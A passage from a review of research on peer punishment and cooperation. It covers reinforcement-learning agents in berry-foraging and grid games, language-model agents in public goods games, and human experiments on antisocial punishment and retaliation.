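These groups also needed punishment less than human groups do. People's contributions usually decline when they cannot punish, but eight of the eleven models with complete results ended up contributing more than three-quarters of the endowment without it. That left little room for punishment to raise contributions, though it does not explain why they fell. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so more capable models may behave differently.

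Poor targeting is a likely reason for the failure. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) used a similar game with four models and 268 combinations of model and wording. In the standard version, 52% of punishments hit agents that had contributed at least their group's average, about what random targeting would produce. Punished agents contributed no more in the next round than unpunished ones.

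Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5. The option to punish lowered final contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens out of 20. In the human experiments Teo used for comparison, it raised contributions by about 12 tokens. At three of the sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment. The largest model tended to punish low contributors instead, but its contributions still fell by about half a token. Teo treats the findings about who gets punished as tentative, because they changed considerably with the wording of the instructions.

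One sentence in the instructions can make these agents behave like second-order free-riders. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, agents punished 6.7 times per run and contributed something in 84.8% of their decisions. When the researchers told agents to take whichever option left them the most credits, punishments fell to about 1.8 per run and agents contributed in only about 6% of decisions. Telling agents instead that they were willing to spend to make a point, even at a cost, added 15.6 punishments per run. The average contribution rose by 1.45 credits out of 20, but agents contributed slightly less often.

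Language models often avoid punishing when they have an alternative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose in each round between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, agents could pay 1 token either to take 3 from another member or to give it 1. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, but all nine models and variants rewarded more often than they punished. Llama-3.3-70B hardly punished and contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens. The reasoning model o1-mini mostly chose the group without sanctions and contributed only 5.4. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not apply to current ones.

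Language models also tend to leave out peer punishment when they write the rules themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had agents deliberate on rules for their group in three environments, with ten runs in each. The agents never proposed that members pay to punish each other, even though the public goods game let an agent spend 1 token to remove 3 from another. The simulation or an overseer would have imposed the penalties they did propose, so no member would have had to pay for enforcement.

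## Shared rules about whom to punish, helpful and harmful

Agents that are willing to punish may still disagree about whom to punish. Suppose a forager is near four other agents, two of which punish it for eating red berries and two for eating green ones. The forager loses 2δ either way, so it has no reason to prefer either colour. If all four punish it for eating red berries instead, it loses 4δ when it eats a red berry and nothing when it eats a green one. A shared rule can therefore create a strong incentive from punishments that would otherwise cancel each other out.

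The calculation gives the same result whether red berries are poisonous, harmless or the best food on the map. A shared rule makes punishment target whatever behaviour it forbids more selectively, but the group gains only if that behaviour was harmful.

### A taboo on a poisonous berry

In the berry game, the designers supplied the rule. Köster and colleagues first described the experiment in 2020 and gave a fuller account in a 2022 journal article, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve independent learners, forage together for 1,000 steps. The berries come in 24 colours. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison has no effect for 100 steps. After that, every berry a poisoned agent eats is worth 1 point instead of 4.

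Berries are plentiful and the poison harms only the eater, so the agents have no conflict over food, but they do have to learn which berry reduces their reward. An agent that eats a berry every five steps eats about 20 others before the poison takes effect, any of which could be the cause. It then loses about 60 points over the next 100 steps, 3 for each of 20 berries. Punishment takes away only 35 points, but it can come soon after the agent eats the pink berry, which makes the connection much easier to learn by trial and error.

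Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three conditions. With "no rules", agents could hit each other but no berry was taboo. Under the "important rule", an agent that ate a pink berry became marked: the other agents saw it change colour, but it did not see the change itself. Under the "silly rule", agents became marked for eating either a pink berry or one particular kind of harmless berry. A hit removed the mark, so agents could earn only one reward for punishing each violation.

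That reward comes from the target:

| Hitting a marked agent | Punisher | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from target to punisher | +35 | −35 | 0 |
| Cost of the hit | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Total | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The transfer alone is zero-sum, but the punisher also gives up 20 points that nobody receives. Hitting a marked agent therefore destroys 20 points in total, compared with 55 for hitting an unmarked agent.

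These payoffs also push agents towards accuracy. If a share p of an agent's hits land on marked targets, punishing is profitable only when 15p > 20(1 − p), which means p must be above 4/7. An agent that fires at random will rarely reach that share. To profit, it has to learn to recognise the mark, which lets it punish accurately even when it did not see the violation.

Köster and colleagues compare the arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could publicly declare acts unlawful, but there was no public force to punish offenders. Citizens had to shun outlaws and could take their property without fear of reprisal.

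Agents in the no-rules condition never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall over training. Under both sets of rules, that time fell quickly. After early learning, groups with rules also had a higher collective return than groups without them, even counting the losses from punishment. Although punishment was negative-sum, it raised the groups' return by giving agents information they could not find alone.

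### Why a pointless taboo helped

For a time in the middle of training, groups with taboos on both a poisonous berry and a harmless one had a higher collective return than groups with a taboo on only the poisonous one. This happened even though the taboo on the harmless berry makes agents give up good food, and each punishment for eating it destroys 20 points without preventing any poisoning. Köster and colleagues compared 15 populations of each kind in each of ten training periods. The difference was statistically significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and remained significant in the fourth and fifth after correction for the ten comparisons.

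The proposed explanation is that the extra taboo gives agents practice in punishing. To punish, an agent has to notice a marked agent, chase it and aim, whichever berry the target ate. Two taboo berries produce more violations early on, so agents have more chances to learn these skills. Agents have to learn to avoid each taboo berry separately, but they learn this faster when others punish violations quickly and reliably. In the later stages, agents in the two-taboo groups ate fewer taboo berries than agents in the one-taboo groups, even though their map had two kinds of taboo berry instead of one.

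If this explanation is right, populations that punish more early in training should spend less time poisoned later. Among populations with one taboo, the two were strongly negatively correlated (−0.79). Among those with two taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be chance in a sample of 15. Agents in a shared world also react to each other in many ways, so the correlation might have other causes.

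Köster and colleagues therefore tested agents individually. They took copies from 20 points in training, switched off learning, and placed each copy in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. They timed how long the copy took to eat the berry or hit the agent, up to 30 steps. Agents trained with two taboos hit the marked agent sooner and took longer to eat the poisonous berry. Populations that were readier to punish early in training again avoided the poison more later (correlations of −0.86 with one taboo and −0.46 with two). The comparison between conditions is good evidence that the second taboo improved both skills, but the evidence that practice in punishing was the reason is weaker because it is still correlational.

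The second taboo also made punishment more accurate over the long run. Every population soon learned not to hit unmarked agents. Some populations with one taboo later went back to hitting them frequently, but none with two taboos did. Köster and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that more training in punishing may have made accurate punishment more stable.

### When the second taboo stops paying

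A forager that eats a berry every five steps earns 0.8 points per step when healthy and 0.2 when poisoned. At that rate, the 20-point loss from one punishment is worthwhile if it spares the group at least 33 steps of poisoning. Punishing an agent for eating a harmless berry prevents no poisoning directly, so it can benefit the group only by making agents better at enforcing the useful taboo. Once they enforce that taboo well, further punishment for eating the harmless berry only loses points.

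The results over training fit this account. Early on, before they had learned to avoid the poison, agents with two taboos ate more forbidden berries and punished each other more than agents with one taboo. In the middle stages, they gained more from better health than they lost. By the end, they still spent less time poisoned, but their collective return was no longer higher. Köster and colleagues attribute this either to the reward agents kept losing by upholding a useless rule or to clumsy ways of avoiding poison, such as moving more slowly.

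In further runs, Köster and colleagues varied the number of players from 6 to 10, the number of berry types from 16 to 28, and the poison's delay from 50 to 150 steps. The second taboo tended to help more when there were more players, and when more berry types or a longer delay made the poison harder to identify. None of these trends was steady. For example, the benefit was greatest with eight players.

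The designers of this game decided which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for enforcing the taboos. Köster and colleagues say that they have not shown that punishment would arise without such a reward. Among people, a taboo can develop from ordinary advice. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, participants passed information along a chain about an inadvisable act, such as eating poisonous berries. Speakers increasingly shortened it to a bare instruction, such as not to eat the berries, and listeners took these instructions for rules. By the fourth generation, participants believed that the act was forbidden and that anyone who did it was liable to punishment.

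### Learning the rule from a public record

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed the designers' list of forbidden acts in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Their agents instead learn what the group disapproves of by observing whom it punishes. The method, called the Classifier Norm Model, has three parts.

An agent has an opportunity to punish another whenever the other is within range of its beam. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. All agents receive a record of every such opportunity, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to drivers honking at bad driving, if a database that all cars could read recorded every honk and every time a driver could have honked but did not.

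Each agent trains a second neural network, a classifier, on the record. The classifier estimates the probability that a member of the group would fire, given what a potential punisher sees.

**A motive to punish with the group.** On top of its points from the game, an agent receives an internal reward:

- +α if it punishes when its classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more;
- −β if it punishes when the classifier puts it below 0.5;
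- 0 if it does not punish.

The designers set β to twice α, so an agent loses more by punishing against the group's pattern than it gains by punishing with it. Like envy in Hughes and colleagues' agents, this internal reward gives an agent an immediate reason to punish. But an envious agent has to know everyone's rewards, whereas these agents need to know only who punished whom and in what circumstances. People appear to use similar information, since *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that they change how they punish after watching others do it.

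At the start of training, the agents fire more or less at random, so there is no rule to learn. The classifier turns small chance differences in this firing into a rule. Its training gives equal total weight to the occasions when agents fired and those when they did not, so it predicts disapproval for anything that is fired at even slightly more often than average.

Suppose that half the agents within range are grey and half are red, and that by chance agents fire at grey ones 6% of the time and at red ones 4% of the time. Grey agents then make up 60% of those hit but only 49.5% of those spared. A classifier trained with equal weights would put the probability of disapproval at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.495), or about 0.55, for a grey agent and at about 0.44 for a red one. Every agent that has learned this gains α by hitting grey agents and loses β by hitting red ones, so it hits grey agents more often.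 This strengthens the pattern in the record and moves the classifiers' estimates further from 0.5. Agents also learn that they can avoid hits by not being grey.

Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It can help a group whose members need to do the same thing, whatever that is.

### Two games that require agreement

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method on two such games. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents eat berries and can replant a patch as red, green or blue. Each patch grows faster when more patches share its colour, so a field of one colour produces about three times as many berries as an even mix. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other colour, and the rest get 2 points for a green one. Agents must agree on a colour, and each would rather eat than plant.

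The table compares four possible outcomes. The figures are relative, with growth in an even mix set to 1. They are calculated as if all agents eat equally, and they exclude the time spent planting and the losses from punishment.

| What the field contains | Reward if the agent prefers red | Reward if it prefers green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of three colours | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| All red | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
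| All green | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The other game is a Cleanup variant with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if agents concentrate on one kind, and do not grow at all if they clean both equally. (The growth formula printed in the appendix gives almost the same rate whatever the agents clean, so it is probably a misprint.)

In both games, an agent's colour shows which work it has recently done, and it can turn grey after eating. A first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards brings a time-out and a fine.

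Groups with the classifier earned higher collective returns than groups of ordinary learners in both Allelopathic Harvest (20 runs) and the Cleanup variant (ten runs). In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour came to cover more than half the patches on average. In the Cleanup variant, agents concentrated on one kind of pollution. The returns include the points lost to punishment but not the internal reward.

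The agents achieved this without punishing less. They hit one another about as often as ordinary learners did in Allelopathic Harvest, and more often in the Cleanup variant. Agents in these games also fire at rivals to get at food, as they do in Gathering, and the classifier changed whom they hit. Vinitsky and colleagues measured this change in Allelopathic Harvest by comparing how likely agents were to be hit when they were grey, when they had planted the most common colour, and when they had planted the second most common. Departing from the most common colour raised an agent's chance of being hit by more with the classifier than it did among ordinary learners. This comparison comes close to measuring selectivity directly, which the earlier experiments with time-outs and fines did not do.

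Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who don't plant, their classifiers learn to approve of planting blue, and punishment then keeps the group planting it. This rule is hard to call simply good or bad. The table shows that all the agents earn more than they would in an even mix, but those that prefer red would earn twice as much in a red field, and those that prefer green twice as much in a green one. An agent that started replanting the field in a better colour would attract punishment.

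### What the learned rule depends on

The classifier's input is a single image, so agents can enforce a rule only if violations leave a visible trace. That trace is colour, and agents respond to it even when it is misleading. In an early version of Allelopathic Harvest, every agent turned grey when it ate. Once a field was nearly all one colour, agents had little left to replant, so they stayed grey and looked like free-riders. They began recolouring berries rapidly to lose the grey. Vinitsky and colleagues then changed the game so that eating turned agents grey less often the more one colour dominated the field.

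They also altered parts of the method in the Cleanup variant, with ten runs for each change:

| Change | Effect on collective return |
|---|---|
| The classifier keeps learning throughout training | Early peak, then a rapid decline |
| Agents learn only from punishments they observe themselves | Better than ordinary learners, worse than with the full record |
| Equal reward and penalty for punishing with and against the group (0.9 each) | Slightly lower, but still better than ordinary learners |

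The last change makes the penalty smaller than the 1 point an apple is worth, so an agent can profit by hitting an innocent rival to get one more apple. Cooperation mostly persisted despite this incentive.

The decline in the first row is more serious. In the main experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps in the Cleanup variant and 100 million in Allelopathic Harvest. They are not sure why this was necessary, but offer two explanations. One possibility is that free-riding falls quickly once agents start to punish it, so if agents continue to fire by accident, they mostly hit cooperators, and a classifier that is still learning starts to label cooperation as the offence. Another is that once free-riders have disappeared, the record contains no new examples of them, and the classifier forgets that the group disapproved of them.

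Freezing the classifier prevents both problems but fixes the agents' idea of a violation at a point the designers chose. A group that has learned to defend blue berries by then will keep treating the same acts as violations for the rest of training. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the method might select only harmful or unfair rules in some games.

### How punishment can stabilise anything

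Boyd and Richerson (1992) made the general argument that punishment allows cooperation, or any other behavior, to evolve in sizable groups. Their examples of what a group might enforce include wearing a tie, being kind to animals and eating the brains of dead relatives.

The incentive condition from earlier, (n − 1)δ(qD − qC) > g, does not depend on defection harming the group. It still applies if a defector is anyone who breaks a given rule and a cooperator is anyone who follows it. If punishment is selective and severe enough, following the rule is the better choice, whatever the rule requires.

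In the five-player game where c and δ are both 0.7 and each player starts a round with 1 point, a rule could require everyone to throw that point away. A player who keeps it gains 1, but the four others can take up to 2.8, so obeying leaves a player better off if selectivity is above 0.36. When everyone obeys, the group loses all 5 of its points every round. It loses no points to punishment because nobody breaks the rule, so there are no enforcement losses that might weaken the rule.

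Players must still be willing to give up some of their own payoff to punish rule-breakers, so second-order free-riding threatens useless rules as well as useful ones. Boyd and Richerson's solution is a strategy that punishes rule-breakers, those who fail to punish them, and those who fail to punish the non-punishers. In the example, a player saves 0.7 by not punishing a rule-breaker. If the other three obedient players each punish that failure, the player loses 2.1, so punishing is the better choice.

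When non-punishers go unpunished, punishers may spread at first if their private benefit from punishing exceeds its cost, but they cannot become more than moderately common, according to Henrich and Boyd's (2001) summary of the earlier model.

This argument explains why a rule persists, but not how it began. A lone player who tried to introduce the rule about throwing points away would have to punish four others and would lose 2.8 points per round doing so. Each of them would lose only 0.7 by ignoring the rule and would save 1. Some other process has to get enough members enforcing the same rule. In the berry game, the designers arranged this, and agents learned to avoid the harmless taboo berry as well as the poisonous one. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, chance patterns in early behaviour led the group to a shared rule.

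### People who enforced a wasteful norm

People may come to an experiment with a rule about whom to punish. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested this by changing one number in the standard public goods game. Contributing normally costs the giver money but raises the group's total earnings. In their version, it lowered that total or left it unchanged.

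In Melbourne, 232 students played 20 rounds in groups of four. In each round, a player received 30 units and could contribute up to 20. In the harmful version, each contributed unit paid 0.2 to every member, so the giver lost 0.8, the other three gained 0.6 between them, and the group lost 0.2. In the neutral version, each unit paid 0.25 to every member and the group broke even. In half the groups, players could also spend 1 unit to take 3 from another member. The players' labels changed every round, so nobody could easily retaliate against a particular punisher.

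| Average contribution per round | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral version | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Harmful version | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Punishment raised contributions in both versions, even though contributing was useless or harmful to the group. As usual, high contributors punished low ones. Players who gave less than the rest of their group received 1.20 punishment points per round, and those who gave more received 0.35, so selectivity was positive. The difference in punishment cost a low contributor about 2.6 units per round, enough to make it worth giving roughly three units more.

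In the harmful version, Abbink and colleagues put the loss at 10.8 units per player over the whole game. This equals the loss from the extra contributions alone (2.7 units × 0.2 × 20 rounds), so it appears to leave out punishment. Groups in this version used an average of 39 punishment points in the first 19 rounds. If each point destroyed 4 units, each player lost another 39 units to punishment, far more than to the wasted contributions. A few groups did much of the punishing. The median group used 12 points, and one used 277.

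Abbink and colleagues tested whether players were enforcing a norm by showing the instructions for the harmful version to 115 other people and asking how socially appropriate each contribution was. These raters could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, so they had a reason to report what they thought others believed. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, even though it was best for the group, whether or not the instructions mentioned punishment.

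Some participants also saw the record of a real game before they answered. Those who had seen more punishment disapproved more strongly of contributing nothing (the rank correlation between the amount of punishment and approval of contributing nothing was −0.67). Participants who saw games without punishment disapproved less strongly than those who saw no record. Punishment may therefore help preserve the belief that justifies it, much as the agents' hits supplied the examples from which their classifiers learned.

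Abbink and colleagues could not tell whether players were following a norm of fairness, a norm of generosity or a private moral conviction. Any of these would usually serve a group well, since sharing outside the laboratory often benefits others by more than the giver loses. The norm was only partly effective, since players in the harmful version contributed 3.4 of a possible 20 units, but those who enforced it kept doing so when it became wasteful. Abbink and colleagues point out that punishing always destroys wealth in the short term, so people who punished only when it was immediately efficient would never punish. The same willingness to punish at a loss lets people enforce both useful and harmful norms.

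## Misdirected punishment, retaliation and the loss of cooperation

Punishment can reduce cooperation even in a group with a useful rule. Members may punish cooperators, by mistake or on purpose, and the targets may retaliate. Agents may also learn that doing nothing is the best way to avoid punishment, or that punishing brings them more reward than the task. Some of these failures have occurred in experiments with learning agents and others in experiments with people.

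Tang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on learning agents. They tested the same punishment rule with and without a working way to recognise defection.

### How adaptive punishment chooses its targets

Tang and colleagues' agents do not choose whether to punish. A built-in rule does it for them, relying on a neural network that each agent trains beforehand to recognise defection. This detector receives what its owner sees and what the other agents are doing, apart from one target. It then gives a probability to every action the target could take, and training shifts these probabilities towards the actions that leave the owner with the least reward. If σ is the set of probabilities and r the owner's reward, the detector learns to maximise

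E[ −r + βH(σ) ],

where the expectation is over target actions drawn from σ. H(σ) is the entropy, which is greater when the probabilities are more even, and β is its weight. Without the entropy term, the detector would put all its probability on the single worst action. With it, the ideal solution makes σ(a) proportional to exp(−r(a)/β), so more harmful actions get higher probabilities.

The rule treats an action as a defection if the detector assigns it a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely. In the five-player public goods game, a target gives the owner 0.6 by contributing and nothing by keeping its endowment. If β were 0.6, the ideal detector would assign 73% to keeping and 27% to contributing. With two actions the threshold is 50%, so only keeping counts as a defection.

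The strength of a punishment is the action's probability divided by the probability of the worst action. The punisher loses this fraction of c, and the target loses the same fraction of δ. Tang and colleagues tested this graded punishment in a public goods game that allowed partial contributions. Agents punished players at full strength for giving nothing, at 0.79 for giving 0.1 and at 0.70 for giving 0.2. They did not punish full contributors.

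The chance of punishing depends on whether earlier punishment worked. The rule divides play into windows of equal length and counts the target's defections in each. Punishment has failed in a window if defections were no rarer than in the previous window, or had hardly moved from their average so far. A window with very few defections never counts as a failure, since punishment may be keeping them rare. The chance of punishing a defection is then

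p = 1 − (number of failed windows) / (number of past windows).

The rule starts p at 1, which amounts to assuming that punishment works. If the target never changes, p then falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

Tang and colleagues train the detector and freeze it before the agents learn how to play. The agents learn from their reward minus the penalties they receive and the reward they lose by punishing others.

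The detector measures harm to its owner, which is not always harm to the group. In Harvest, a rival that eats from a dense patch next to the owner takes an apple the owner could have had, but does the group almost no harm. A rival that strips a distant patch harms the group without reducing the owner's reward on that step. The detector would probably flag the first rival rather than the second.

### Four spatial games

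Tang and colleagues tested the method in four games played on small grids.

| Game | Agents | Grid | Cooperative choice | Selfish choice | c and δ | Most a target can lose at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | 5 × 5 | Leave coins of the other agent's colour | Take them: +1 for the taker, −2 for the other agent | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | 8 × 8 | Clear a snow pile: +6 for everyone, −4 for the agent that clears it | Wait for another agent to clear it | 2.1 | 6.3 |
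| Stag hunt | 4 | 8 × 8 | Hunt a stag with at least one partner: 10 points, shared | Hunt a hare alone: 1 point | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Foraging | 12 | 10 × 10 | Leave forbidden berries alone | Eat one: 4 points, but ordinary berries fall from 3 points to 1 for good | 0.7 | 7.7 |

The last column shows the punishment a target receives if every other agent sees it and punishes at full strength. In each game, this punishment is larger than the direct reward for the selfish choice. In Foraging, only some agents can harvest the forbidden berries.

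Tang and colleagues compared their method with seven others. Four are general learning methods, to which they added a punishing action:

- independent learners that use an actor-critic method;
- LOLA, in which agents take account of how the others learn;
- social influence, which rewards agents for affecting what others do;
- D3C, in which agents learn to mix their rewards.

The other three are methods of punishment. LPOLA rewards agents for predicting what others will do and penalising them when the prediction comes true. The Classifier Norm Model, which Vinitsky and colleagues also used, rewards agents for punishing whatever the group seems to disapprove of. The last trains a separate network to decide whom to punish, with the group's total reward as its goal.

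Each result is an average over five training runs with different random seeds. Adaptive punishment did best in all four games. In the Coin Game, its agents stopped taking each other's coins soonest. D3C agents learned this more slowly, and LOLA and social influence agents learned it only partly. In the snowdrift game, adaptive punishers cleared all the snow, while agents trained with most of the other methods left many piles because they waited for each other. In the stag hunt, most agents trained with other methods hunted hares. D3C did well in the first two games but worse than plain independent learners in Foraging.

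Independent learners could punish in every game but never learned to do so well. More surprisingly, neither did agents whose punishment network was trained to maximize the group's reward. This objective removes the incentive for second-order free-riding, but the network still has to learn that many small punishments now will change another agent's behaviour later.

The comparison favours adaptive punishment in some ways. Tang and colleagues ran their own versions of the rival methods, which may not have performed at their best in these games. In at least four of the rival methods, punishment was an ordinary action, so an agent presumably had to use its move to punish. Adaptive punishers can move and punish on the same step, and need only have the target in view. The games are also simple, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

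The scores don't subtract losses from punishment. In the stag hunt, one punishment at full strength destroys 0.8 points, so ten would cancel 8 of the 19 points the group earned. Tang and colleagues tracked punishment in only two games, the public goods game and the stag hunt, and the agents in both punished little by the end of training. The final scores in those games are therefore probably close to the true returns, but the learning curves leave out what the agents lost to punishment earlier in training.

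### An untrained detector

Tang and colleagues then replaced the trained detector with a network with random weights. In a separate test, they kept the trained detector but fixed the probability of punishing a defection at 1.

| Collective reward before punishment losses | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 18.96 | 439.3 |
| Untrained detector | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |
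| Chance of punishing fixed at 1 | 24.6 | 119.5 | 18.96 | 438.8 |

Using an untrained detector made results much worse in every game. Each cleared snow pile adds 20 points to the group's total (6 for each of four agents, minus 4), so the snowdrift scores equal about six cleared piles with the trained detector and between one and two with the untrained one. Fixing the chance of punishing at 1 made almost no difference, so when all the agents are learning, choosing the right targets matters far more than punishing less often.

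A score near zero in the Coin Game could mean that the agents stopped collecting coins or that they took every coin they could reach. An agent gains 1 point for each coin it takes, but if it takes coins indiscriminately, about half of them deduct 2 points from the other agent, so the scores also average about zero.

The stag hunt result is less ambiguous. Agents that ignored the stags and hunted hares would still have earned a point for each hare, so a total of 0.01 means the agents caught almost nothing.

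How the rule sets punishment strength probably made this worse. Suppose an untrained detector gives five actions nearly equal probabilities of 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. The first two are above the threshold of 0.20, so the rule treats them as defections. It then divides each by the highest probability and punishes them at strengths of 1 and 0.95, although the detector has learned nothing about either action. In the stag hunt, three such punishers could take up to 1.2 points from an agent on a single step, which is more than a hare is worth. An agent would do better to look for the actions that happen to be punished least than to hunt.

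The incentive condition does not predict this because it compares only cooperating with defecting. If punishment falls equally on both, selectivity is zero and the choice between them stays the same. But an agent in a grid world can also stand still or wander, and if those actions lead to fewer fines, it may stop doing either. Free-riders in Cleanup can likewise avoid fines by staying idle.

A random detector is an extreme case. Tang and colleagues did not test one that was right most of the time, so their results do not show how many mistakes a group can tolerate. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's work, third-party punishers continued to punish some cooperators. Cooperation still spread, although each of these punishments reduced the group's reward.

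### When punishing becomes the goal

With the Classifier Norm Model, both agents in the Coin Game ended up punishing every action. They earned the internal reward for punishing in line with the group, and neither learned to collect coins.

The method can produce this outcome because the agents' classifiers learn from the agents' own punishments. If both agents punish an action often, the classifiers predict disapproval of it, and punishing it brings a net reward. Once this is true of every action, an agent can always gain internal reward by punishing. Suppose punishing takes one step and yields a net 0.5 points, while an agent can reach a coin worth 1 point every five steps. Punishing then yields 0.5 points per step, compared with 0.2 for collecting coins.

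LPOLA had a similar problem. Its agents neglected the game in favour of the reward for punishing, and earned less than plain independent learners in the snowdrift game, the stag hunt and Foraging.

Vinitsky and colleagues got much better results from the Classifier Norm Model in their own, larger games, where it raised collective returns. Their tuning included stopping the classifiers' training partway through. Tang and colleagues' result therefore shows that the collapse can happen, but not how often it would in a well-tuned version.

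Bonuses for punishing also worked in the experiments of Köster and colleagues and of Dasgupta and Musolesi, where the designers decided who counted as an offender. An agent that punished everyone would have lost reward for each innocent agent it punished, no matter how many others did the same. When the agents' own behaviour defines the offence, nothing outside the group corrects misdirected punishment.

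Adaptive punishers receive no reward for punishing, so they cannot fall into this trap. They also cannot stop punishing when it lowers their own reward too much, because they have no choice under the rule.

### People who punish cooperators knowingly

Learning agents punish cooperators when they cannot recognise defection or have not yet learned how. In Herrmann and colleagues' 16-city experiment, many human participants punished cooperators even though they could see exactly what everyone had contributed.

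The students played the standard public goods game in fixed groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. A player could assign up to 10 deduction points to each other group member. Each point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. Players did not learn who had punished them.

Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. This includes a player who gave 2 tokens punishing someone who gave 3. Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and most common in Muscat, and the effect of allowing punishment varied with how common it was.

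| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Across the 16 cities, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and average contributions was −0.90. Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities, though the evidence was statistically weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. Antisocial punishment thus cancelled the usual gain in cooperation without clearly pushing contributions below their level without punishment. When contributions stay the same, as they did in Muscat, punishment still lowers the group's earnings, because each deduction point destroys 4 tokens.

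The pattern also held across individual groups. In a regression on 273 groups, each additional point of antisocial punishment was associated with contributions about 2.2 tokens lower, and each additional point of punishment for free-riding with contributions 0.5 tokens higher. When Herrmann and colleagues controlled for differences between cities, the association with antisocial punishment fell to 1.3 tokens, while the one with punishment for free-riding stayed at 0.5. These are correlations, and groups that cooperate badly for other reasons may also be more inclined to punish their best contributors.

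Revenge is one likely motive for antisocial punishment. Players who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, even after allowing for what everyone had contributed. They did not know who had punished them, but had good reason to suspect high contributors. The effect was clear in seven cities, weaker in two and not significant in the other seven, so revenge probably does not explain all of it. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some players wanted to do better than the others, disliked generous people for making them look bad, or punished anyone who stood out. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging.

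Independent learners lack most of these motives, since they have no reason to resent a generous neighbour. Envious agents come closest to having them because they fine whoever is ahead, and in a game with unequal opportunities that may be a careful cooperator.

### Retaliation

Players who can identify their punishers can retaliate against them. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) added this possibility to the standard game. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

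*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), an earlier version of the study, describes the design in detail. Groups of four played ten rounds. After seeing the contributions, players could buy punishment points, each of which took 10% of the target's income for that round. The targets then saw who had punished them and could buy points against only those players. Player labels changed every round, so players could not retaliate against a particular person in a later round.

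| Average contribution in fixed groups, out of 20 | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Punishment and counter-punishment | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Punishment only | 14.8 | 12.5 |

The first two rows come from the same six groups and the last from three others, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Groups with counter-punishment still contributed more than they did without any punishment, but unlike groups with ordinary punishment, they could not sustain the higher contributions.

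Players retaliated against 30% of the 91 punishments in fixed groups, and against 25% of the 136 in groups that changed every round. In the fixed groups, about 44% of retaliations matched the original punishment and 41% exceeded it.

The threat of retaliation did more damage than actual retaliation. Players punished less often than in Fehr and Gachter's earlier experiment, although they had more free-riders to punish. In fixed groups, only 30% of targets raised their contributions after being punished, compared with 89% in the earlier experiment. Average earnings were lower than without punishment in six of the ten rounds in fixed groups and nine of the ten in changing groups.

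One persistent free-rider was often enough to break down a group's cooperation. In one group, three players contributed all 20 tokens for most of the game while the fourth never contributed more than 13. From the seventh round, the three cut their contributions sharply. In another group, one player bought 77 punishment points without getting the others to cooperate, and eventually contributed less as well.

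If a target retaliates with probability ρ and equal force, the expected cost of punishing rises from c to c + ρδ. With c = 1, δ = 3 and ρ = 0.25, it rises from 1 to 1.75. More severe punishment then has no clear advantage, because a larger δ deters defectors but also raises the punisher's expected cost. This higher cost makes second-order free-riding more tempting.

Other experiments suggest that the damage depends on the setting. Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, gave players fixed labels so that they could track one another's conduct throughout the game. The option to retaliate did not lower cooperation compared with earlier games without counter-punishment. Communication mattered more, since players contributed and earned more whenever they could talk. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment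 in Public Goods Games*, found that sanctions had only modest effects when players could retaliate, whether individuals or teams of three made the decisions.

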